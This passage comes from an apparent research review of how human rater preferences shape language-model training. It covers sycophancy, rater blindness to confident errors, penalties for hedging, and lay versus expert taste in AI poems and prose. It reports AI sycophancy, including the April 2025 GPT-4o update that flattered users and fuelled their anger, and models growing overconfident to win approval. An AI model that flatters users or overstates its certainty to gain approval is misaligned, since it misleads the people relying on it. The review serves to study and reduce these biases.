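The regression by Sharma and colleagues held grammar, structure and quality of writing equal, so smoother prose probably doesn't explain why matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to be preferred. It also held friendliness, empathy and politeness equal, so a friendly tone doesn't fully explain it either. But an answer can be easy to accept because of what it says, and being told you are right can feel supportive in any tone. GPT-4's labels for these features would not capture either effect.

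In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used raters who had not written the prompts. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers messages in which a user stated one of them. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

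Warmth alone doesn't explain why difficulty would matter, since a correction is no less supportive when the subject is obscure. A preference for answers that match raters' own beliefs could explain it, because more raters probably share the harder misconceptions. Persuasion could also explain it, since the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts for its high score. Recording raters' beliefs beforehand would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

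People also like sycophantic answers about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated such answers higher in quality and trusted the models more. The researchers found no personal trait that reliably strengthened or weakened this effect. Because the answers were about the participants themselves, a preference for warmth and a preference for agreement would both predict this result.

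There is better evidence that rewarding warmth can produce sycophancy, though it comes from model judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained copies of a small Llama model to produce answers favoured by judges that emphasized it, and other copies with judges that emphasized its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The difference is small, but the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, whereas the direction of the difference varied among 20 randomly chosen values.

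The argument that sycophancy is a familiarity effect currently rests on an analogy with the laboratory findings. Self-agreement and warmth are better supported explanations, but no study has measured how much each contributes.

### Raters who label their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because that rater always shares the user's beliefs, while an independent rater shares them only some of the time. If raters favour answers they agree with, a dataset labelled this way should produce a more sycophantic reward model.

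Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture directly, and comparing existing datasets is not a good substitute. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions and prefer agreement, as the conjecture predicts. But Community Alignment's annotators show almost no such preference, even though they also wrote many of their own prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that researchers supplied the first prompt in some conversations and annotators wrote all the later ones. The researchers also had a model generate first-turn answers that reflected different values, so the annotators' choices were unlike those in Chatbot Arena.

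To test this conjecture properly, researchers would have people write prompts, then randomly assign them to label answers to their own prompts or to someone else's. If people preferred agreement more when labeling answers to their own prompts, that would support the conjecture, but it would not show that self-agreement was the cause. People may also enjoy support more when they are the ones receiving it. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask independent raters for their opinions first, then compare each prompt's writer with the raters who share the writer's view.

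### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved feedback from users on their own conversations. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

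The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

A calculation shows how a change in weighting could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreeing answers, while user feedback scores agreeing answers 0.6 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, corrections score 0.12 higher overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, agreeing answers score 0.06 higher, so training now increases agreement even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

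OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who tried the new version and seemed to like it. This trial and the new reward both relied on users' approval, so both could favour the same mistake. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly cautions that a good rating may mean only that an answer agreed with the user.

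The case fits the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of user feedback, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in an experiment with 14 models. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and at least slightly in every model. The models received no further training, so the increase came from the profile.

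### Training models to consider other people

Correcting false claims requires knowing what is true, but many users ask for personal advice that has no established correct answer. A model that tells someone they were right to insult a friend may be socially sycophantic, meaning it affirms the user's actions or self-image more than it should.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce this by building preference pairs without human raters. Given a description of a conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists other people the user's actions could affect and keeps the most relevant. In one example, a researcher wants AI to write their reviews of conference papers, and the people affected include the people who wrote the papers. The model being trained then writes several answers, some from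 those people's points of view. The frozen copy judges whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each answer. Each pair consists of a chosen answer that everyone would accept and a rejected answer that someone would veto, and the model is trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
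| Statements of intent to cause harm | Model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts in which a crowd judged the user to be wrong | Model sides with the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| The same conflict told by each side | Model clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The ideal value for every measure is zero. The test with two narrators is especially useful because it doesn't depend on knowing who was right. A model that tells both people they were not at fault is siding with whoever is speaking. The crowd's verdicts are a less reliable standard because they came from the top-rated replies on a Reddit forum, so they reflect popularity as well as judgment.

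The method replaces human raters with a model's predictions of what people would accept, so it avoids rewarding raters' preference for agreement. It may still be biased, because the frozen copy starts out as sycophantic as the model being trained. Its success shows that developers can reduce social sycophancy without first knowing why human raters favour agreement.

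## Confident wording and the errors raters miss

Raters can overlook a model's mistakes as well as a user's, and a confident tone seems to make this more likely. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much factual errors lower raters' scores and whether an answer's tone makes raters less likely to notice the errors.

### How much factual errors count

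The study used 900 answers to three kinds of request: summarizing a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers, instructed to look facts up, checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. A separate group, who never saw the list of errors, scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

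A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, much more than false statements or misrepresentations of information from the request. The regression gave four kinds of error no weight, but they were too rare for the study to measure their effect.

Some of the low weight probably comes from inattention, so it doesn't show that raters are indifferent to truth. Refusals are obvious, but raters have to look for false claims, and nobody had told the second group to do so. When the crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, those scores followed nearly every kind of error more closely than the second group's did. These crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and noise of this kind can shrink a regression weight.

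*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of preferences between long answers, reports a similar pattern in about 5,000 judgments from sources including Chatbot Arena, Reddit and Stack Exchange. Coherence and completeness predicted people's choices best, and factuality had only moderate weight. Automated tools scored the answers on these qualities, so the result also depends on how well those tools check facts.

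Confidence may also have more opportunities than accuracy to affect a rater's choice, because paired answers differ in it more often. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing preference data, 43% of the answer pairs in one set of public chatbot comparisons differed in how confident they sounded, but only 30% differed in factual correctness. The figures were 44% and 26% in a second human preference dataset, and 22% and 14% in a third.

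### How one fault affects other ratings

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. They had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so the mismatch should lower the score for relevance but not for factual accuracy.

Raters noticed the mismatch and scored the misplaced answer lower than its partner more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced answers. They did not report more repetition or refusals, which are easier to see. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' early impression of an answer influences how they judge each separate quality.

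Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that fluent prose can produce what psychologists call the halo effect, so that raters mistake fluency for truth. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used subjective rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

The misplaced answers are evidence of a halo effect, in which an answer's irrelevance made raters judge its other qualities more harshly. They aren't evidence that fluency has a similar effect, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair and they should have been about equally fluent. Some raters may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this question", despite their instructions, but this wouldn't explain the extra reports of self-contradiction.

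### Varying the tone with hidden instructions

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the style of five models' answers. They used four styles: cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, authoritative and persuasive, in simple words as if for a child, and in technical language as if from an expert. Including answers written without a style instruction, the models produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups rated the answers' overall quality, their errors, and how assertive and complex they were.

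The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Raters reported | Researchers found | Gap in points | Raters' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 | 21% |
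| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 | 24% |

Raters reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. But the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, and an error rate nearly twice as high in the assertive ones.

Judging from the percentages they reported, the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The difference between the assertive answers and those written without a style instruction could easily be due to chance. The difference between assertive and cautious answers is more reliable, partly because the raters' reports cover many more answers.

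The instructions also changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Errors may simply be easier to spot in a short answer. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

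In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of a model's reasoning while keeping its content fixed. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, with the model's moral verdict and step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some left out a step, contradicted itself or invented a detail. The researchers made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "without doubt"), with almost no change in length. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident.

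These rates seem to include reports of errors in sound reasoning. They average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report an error whether or not there is one. Raters would then miss more false claims, but that is different from being worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

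Whether the wording was hedged or confident affected how closely people examined the reasoning, but had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.70 for hedged wording and 3.78 for confident wording.

### Does confidence raise an answer's score?

Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness could therefore account for up to 46% of the variation in quality scores, and complexity for up to 28%. These shares overlap because raters tended to find complex answers more assertive.

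The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. Good answers may sound more assertive because they contain more definite information. Raters also judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, which may have strengthened the correlation because good answers are usually more persuasive.

The hidden instructions give better evidence about what caused the scores. The cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while asking for assertive or complex language raised scores only slightly. Raters therefore seem to have penalized caution more than they rewarded extra assertiveness. Some of the penalty was deserved, because a cautious answer that avoids the question is less useful.

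Each participant in the study by Park and colleagues saw only one explanation. A confident tone might affect approval more when a rater sees a confident and a hedged answer side by side, as in a preference pair.

### Ease, confidence and apparent expertise

An assertive answer might seem better because it is easy to read, sounds certain, or seems to come from a knowledgeable writer. These qualities often occur together, but not always. "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" is easy to read and confident, but it is false and shows no special expertise. "It might be Port Vila" is almost as easy to read and is correct, but it isn't confident. A specialist's paper can seem expert while being hard to read and full of qualifications.

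The laboratory studies of the truth effect varied ease and repetition, while the experiments on tone varied confidence. Replacing "might" with "definitely" barely changes how hard a sentence is to read. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report measuring reading effort, so ease may have contributed slightly, but their results can be explained without it.

Raters gave higher quality scores to answers with more complex language, which counts against the idea that they simply prefer easier text. Complexity made little difference to how many errors they reported. They reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate for simple answers and about a quarter for complex ones.

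But raters may have liked the complex answers for their content, or disliked the simple ones because text written for a child can seem patronizing to an adult. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) separates complexity into unfamiliar words, amount of information and length. It also warns that the Flesch–Kincaid readability formula, which Hosking and colleagues used to check their answers' reading level, is an unreliable measure of complexity. Raters could prefer complex answers for their extra information and still prefer the easier of two answers with the same information.

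Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that harder-to-read text can also be more persuasive. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz. As they took it, they chatted with a partner who argued for either the right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and human partners succeeded 35.4% of the time.

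Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14. By the study's measure, 25% of Claude's words were difficult, compared with 17% of people's. The researchers tested whether five features could explain Claude's advantage: length, emotional tone, hedges, strongly emphatic words such as "deeply", and words of extreme certainty such as "completely". When all five were in the same statistical model, only words of extreme certainty helped explain the advantage.

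Confidence would explain this better than ease would, but the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not vary the wording themselves, so words of extreme certainty might accompany some other persuasive feature. DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

There is little direct evidence that people trust a model's answers more when the answers are easy to read or predictable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers slightly less when the question was less predictable to a language model. The correlation was −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in trust, and it concerns the predictability of the question rather than the answer.

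Researchers who want to isolate the effect of reading ease cannot just ask a language model to make a text smoother. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that when models rewrite scientific findings, they distort how certain the claims sound. If raters preferred the rewritten version, they might be responding to its more confident wording rather than its smoothness.

### Why raters reject hedged answers

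Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against uncertainty in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

In paired comparisons, hedged answers won 8% less often than strongly worded ones and 9% less often than plain ones, which expressed neither doubt nor certainty. Plain answers won slightly more often than strongly worded ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty but don't particularly like expressions of certainty.

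However, readers tend to take a plain statement as confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a model's answer. They chose to rely on the model nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore sound sure of a false claim without words such as "definitely". These participants all lived in the United States, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too.

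The preference datasets don't show that raters were wrong to reject hedged answers, because the researchers did not match the paired answers for accuracy. When they tested nine models on exam questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, but only 32% of the hedged ones were. If the same was true in the preference data, raters who chose the answer without a hedge would often have chosen the right one. Even when both answers are right, a user has reason to prefer the one that is stated clearly.

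When a direct answer and a hedged answer are both wrong, the hedged one is better because it warns the reader to check. But every reward model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. The models' accuracy in recognizing correct answers also fell by 22.6% on average when those answers contained a hedge.

A reward model can penalize hedging much more strongly than the choices in its training data would suggest. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model that gave average scores of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 2.68 between certain and hedged openings implies odds of about 15 to 1 against the hedge, whereas the choices in the datasets were close to even. But the test answers stopped before naming a city, so scores for complete answers could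 be quite different.

A newer experiment shows that hedging can help readers judge a model's work. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether one partner in a puzzle task had placed a piece as the other had asked. The partner had placed only 36% of pieces correctly in the tasks that supplied the examples. Participants rated the chance of a correct placement at 77.6 out of 100 after a generic message and 56.1 after a hedged one. They were also better at telling correct placements from wrong ones after a hedged message. Messages that hedged when the partner's own uncertainty was high did not bring a similar improvement, so the benefit depends on where the hedges appear.

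### Longer explanations

Length can also make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

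People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at recognizing which answers were correct. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be meaningful. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

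A hundred words take more effort to read than nine, so the total effort of reading can't explain this result. A long explanation may instead suggest that its writer knows the subject. Most participants were not experts in the exam subjects and could not easily judge the reasoning.

Detail can have the opposite effect when readers are able to check it. In the puzzle experiment, messages that described the placement in more detail lowered its perceived correctness from 77.6 to 67.3, although they sounded as confident as the generic ones. Participants could probably see that the description didn't match the original request.

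Raters may also want longer answers for good reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length influenced people's ratings more than any other feature, although it was not in the survey of their priorities. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and only 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

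### Confidence after training, and the need for feedback

If raters mark down hedged answers, preference training should make models hedge less. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models from different training stages. The base model and the SFT model expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the model trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality, but the models also differed in size and training data. Other research found that training a model on human approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

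People can learn to distrust a confident model if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

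The experiment varied the assistants' accuracy rather than their tone. Still, it suggests that raters, who seldom get such feedback, won't learn from experience alone when to distrust a confident answer.

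## How lay and expert readers judge poems and stories

Raters judge poems and stories mostly by their own response, because feedback cannot show them that a poem was bad the way it can show them that a factual answer was wrong. What feels easy or familiar to them depends on what they have read, so preference data for creative writing depend on which raters the developer hires.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

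In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared 50 poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, with 50 that ChatGPT wrote in those poets' styles. According to Davis's critical reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the prompt asked only for a short poem in the poet's style, and the researchers kept the first five results regardless of quality. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022. The results are weak evidence of how well current models write, but useful evidence about readers.

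In the first experiment, at least 950 people each saw five poems by one named poet and five imitations, and judged which were which. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Of the participants, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience of poetry did no better.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that a named poet had written each poem, told another that an AI program had, and told a third group of 230 people nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the data. When asked how good each poem was, the group told nothing gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. This gap of 1.12 points was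 larger than the effect of the label, as naming a poet rather than an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points. Porter and Machery report that the AI poems also scored higher on the other qualities.

After rating each poem, the third group guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They thought a human had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones. For each extra point a participant gave a poem, the chance that they attributed it to a human rose by 11.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether liking a poem made people think a human wrote it, or thinking a human wrote it made them like it. Either way, asking raters which of two answers sounds more human would not be an independent check on which one they like.

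### Were the AI poems easier to read?

Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. In the first experiment, participants wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI poems. The human poems reward close study, which casual readers may not have time for. Davis finds the AI poems banal but thinks Porter and Machery's explanation is clearly right.

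The form of the AI poems supports this explanation. One of the 50 copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the rest, all but two were in a simple alternating meter, and nearly all rhymed in couplets or alternate lines. Their vocabulary was also easier than that of the human poems. Regular rhyming verse is easy to process, and it may also be closest to what occasional readers expect of a poem. Ease and familiarity therefore favoured the same poems, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

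The experiment also can't show that either was the cause. Different people gave the ratings and wrote the comments about poems not making sense. The AI poems in the second experiment imitated poets other than the five whose real poems people rated, so the subjects and moods differed too. Some of the human poems were hard for reasons unrelated to merit. For example, four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection were in Middle English. Davis adds that most of the chosen poets did not write for a mass audience, and that poems by Longfellow or Robert Frost might have done better. The AI and human poems therefore differed in how accessible they were as well as in who wrote them.

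AI and human poems can receive largely similar ratings when the form is short and fixed, as haiku did in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026). Trained readers can still find poems by newer models less natural than human ones. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Human poems averaged 48.8 out of 80 points, and ordinary GPT-5.2 poems averaged 26.2. Poems that GPT-5.2 wrote with guidance on form averaged 45.0, which was not significantly different from the human score.

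### Trained writers and general readers

Prose allows a better-controlled comparison. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, so the paired passages covered the same content.

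The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which was AI-written. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written passage in some trials and the one closer to the author's style in others, making 10,920 judgments in total.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. They cut each author's books into short excerpts, had a model summarize the content of each one, and trained GPT-4o to produce the excerpt from the summary. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

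| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives win rates for the fine-tuned models but mainly odds ratios for the prompted ones. For the fine-tuned models, which have both figures, each odds ratio is the square of the odds implied by the win rate. This report therefore calculates the prompted models' win rates from the square roots of their odds ratios.

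General and expert readers disagreed sharply about the prompted models. General readers thought the AI passages were better written but no closer to the author's style, so better imitation does not explain their preference. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text to human writing.

General readers agreed with one another about the quality of prompted passages only slightly more than chance would predict. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained writers' was 0.41. General readers' labels are therefore noisy, but averaging them would not remove the readers' preference for the AI passages.

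### What each group rewarded

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave for their preferences. The study appears to use the same passages and trained writers as an earlier one, with 131 lay judges, so it is not an independent replication. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being "easier to follow". One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Trained writers wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and characters' thoughts.

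Ease of reading still influenced some of the trained writers. One said in an interview, after learning which passages were AI-written, that they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

These explanations fit a preference for ease among general readers, but the results from the fine-tuned models are harder to explain. A detector recognized 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, yet general readers' preference for the AI passages rose from 57% to 70%. If they had simply liked the usual chatbot style, removing it should have lowered that preference. They may have liked chatbot prose because it was clear or polished, and the fine-tuned prose may have kept those qualities. The two conditions also used different sets of authors and models, which could also explain the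 change.

Trained writers, by contrast, chose a prompted passage less often when the detector rated it more likely to be AI-written. Clichés statistically accounted for about 16% of that relationship. The writers may have disliked clichés in any text, or they may have recognized patterns typical of chatbots and marked the passage down for them.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) compared the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier datasets. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the texts, then grouped readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and range of vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone.

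Lay readers preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons in one dataset, and expert readers preferred it in 2.2% of comparisons in another. Much of this gap could come from differences in the texts, because the lay readers compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

Predictability, measured by log-likelihood under a small chat model, was similarly useful for predicting both groups' choices. This importance score does not show whether readers preferred more or less predictable text, so lay readers could have favoured predictable stories while experts avoided them. The experts who judged the *New Yorker* stories did prefer the less predictable texts, but those were also the stories by professional authors.

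### Does expertise remove the bias or change it?

Expertise could make readers rely less on how easy a text is to read by giving them other criteria. It could also change which texts feel easy. Someone who has read hundreds of literary novels may follow a broken chronology without effort and find a tidy moral at the end jarring. Their preference for the broken chronology would then also come from familiarity, but with different texts.

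The prose study cannot show whether the trained writers' closer agreement reflects better judgment or shared training. They judged passages by people from similar programmes, who had probably learned similar conventions. This may have favoured the human-written passages. The trained writers were also better paid than the general readers and had done the writing task themselves, so they may have read more carefully for reasons unrelated to taste.

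When the fine-tuned models adopted the style of published literary books, the trained writers came to prefer the AI passages. This shows that they did not favor passages simply because humans wrote them. But we would expect the same result whether they were recognizing good prose or favoring the kind of prose they knew.

Research on visual art offers only hints about how readers judge text. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people rated artworks they had already seen slightly higher (3.4 against 3.2), with no reliable difference between experts and others. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found that viewers with more art expertise came to like difficult portraits just by becoming familiar with them, while inexperienced viewers had to evaluate them repeatedly. If the same holds for prose, familiarity still affects experts, but they need less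 help to become comfortable with difficult work.

To test directly whether expertise removes the bias toward familiar text, researchers could have experts from two literary traditions, such as crime fiction and experimental fiction, judge stories from both. If it does, the two groups should largely agree about which stories are well made. If expertise only changes which writing feels familiar, each group should favour its own tradition, even among stories that outside judges consider equally good.

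### Does reading AI text change people's taste?

People who use chatbots every day might come to like chatbot prose, or they might grow tired of it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by assigning people to read AI or human prose for some time and then measuring which they prefer.

The closest evidence is about conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and personal for some participants and cool and formal for others. After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen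 for the cool ones. Helpfulness ratings did not converge in this way.

The rise for the cool versions resembles a mere-exposure effect, and the fall for the warm ones resembles boredom. Both effects could happen with prose, but warmth in a conversation differs from style in a story. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

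Other findings are less direct. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, but they were choosing a partner rather than judging writing. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports that daily users of AI writing tools felt more comfortable reading AI-generated text. The difference was very small, and people already comfortable with such text may have used the tools more. Frequent use may not even teach people to recognize AI prose. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who often used language models were no better at identifying it.

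### What recruitment does to the reward

We can calculate what a reward model would learn from each group without knowing why the groups differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the prompted models' prose scores 0.30 higher than the human writers' prose based on the general readers' choices, and 1.02 lower based on the trained writers' choices.

Suppose a reference model writes in each of these two styles half the time, and every pair of passages is treated alike. With β = 0.1, training on the general readers' labels would raise its use of the chatbot style to about 95%, while training on the trained writers' labels would lower it to almost zero.

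A model trained on a mix of labels from trained writers and general readers would not satisfy both groups. If each group supplied half the labels, the chatbot style would win 42% of the comparisons, but the trained model would use it only about 4% of the time. If trained writers supplied less than about a quarter of the labels, the model would instead favor the style general readers prefer. A developer who changed the mix of raters to save money could reverse the model's style without changing anything else.

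Whether lay or expert readers make better raters depends on the purpose. Lay readers' labels may better represent the people who will use a chatbot, while a novelist who asks for an imitation of Wallace needs raters who will accept long sentences. The choice matters less when the answers include prose that both groups like. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones, so either group's labels would have raised the score of that style. However, raters can reward such prose only if it appears in some of the answers they compare.

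## Whether model judges share the preference for predictable text

Developers who distrust their human raters' taste could use model judges instead, which already supply much preference data and don't get bored or tire of long sentences. But predictability may affect a model's judgments more directly than a person's, because language models learn by predicting text.

### Why judges seem to prefer their own answers

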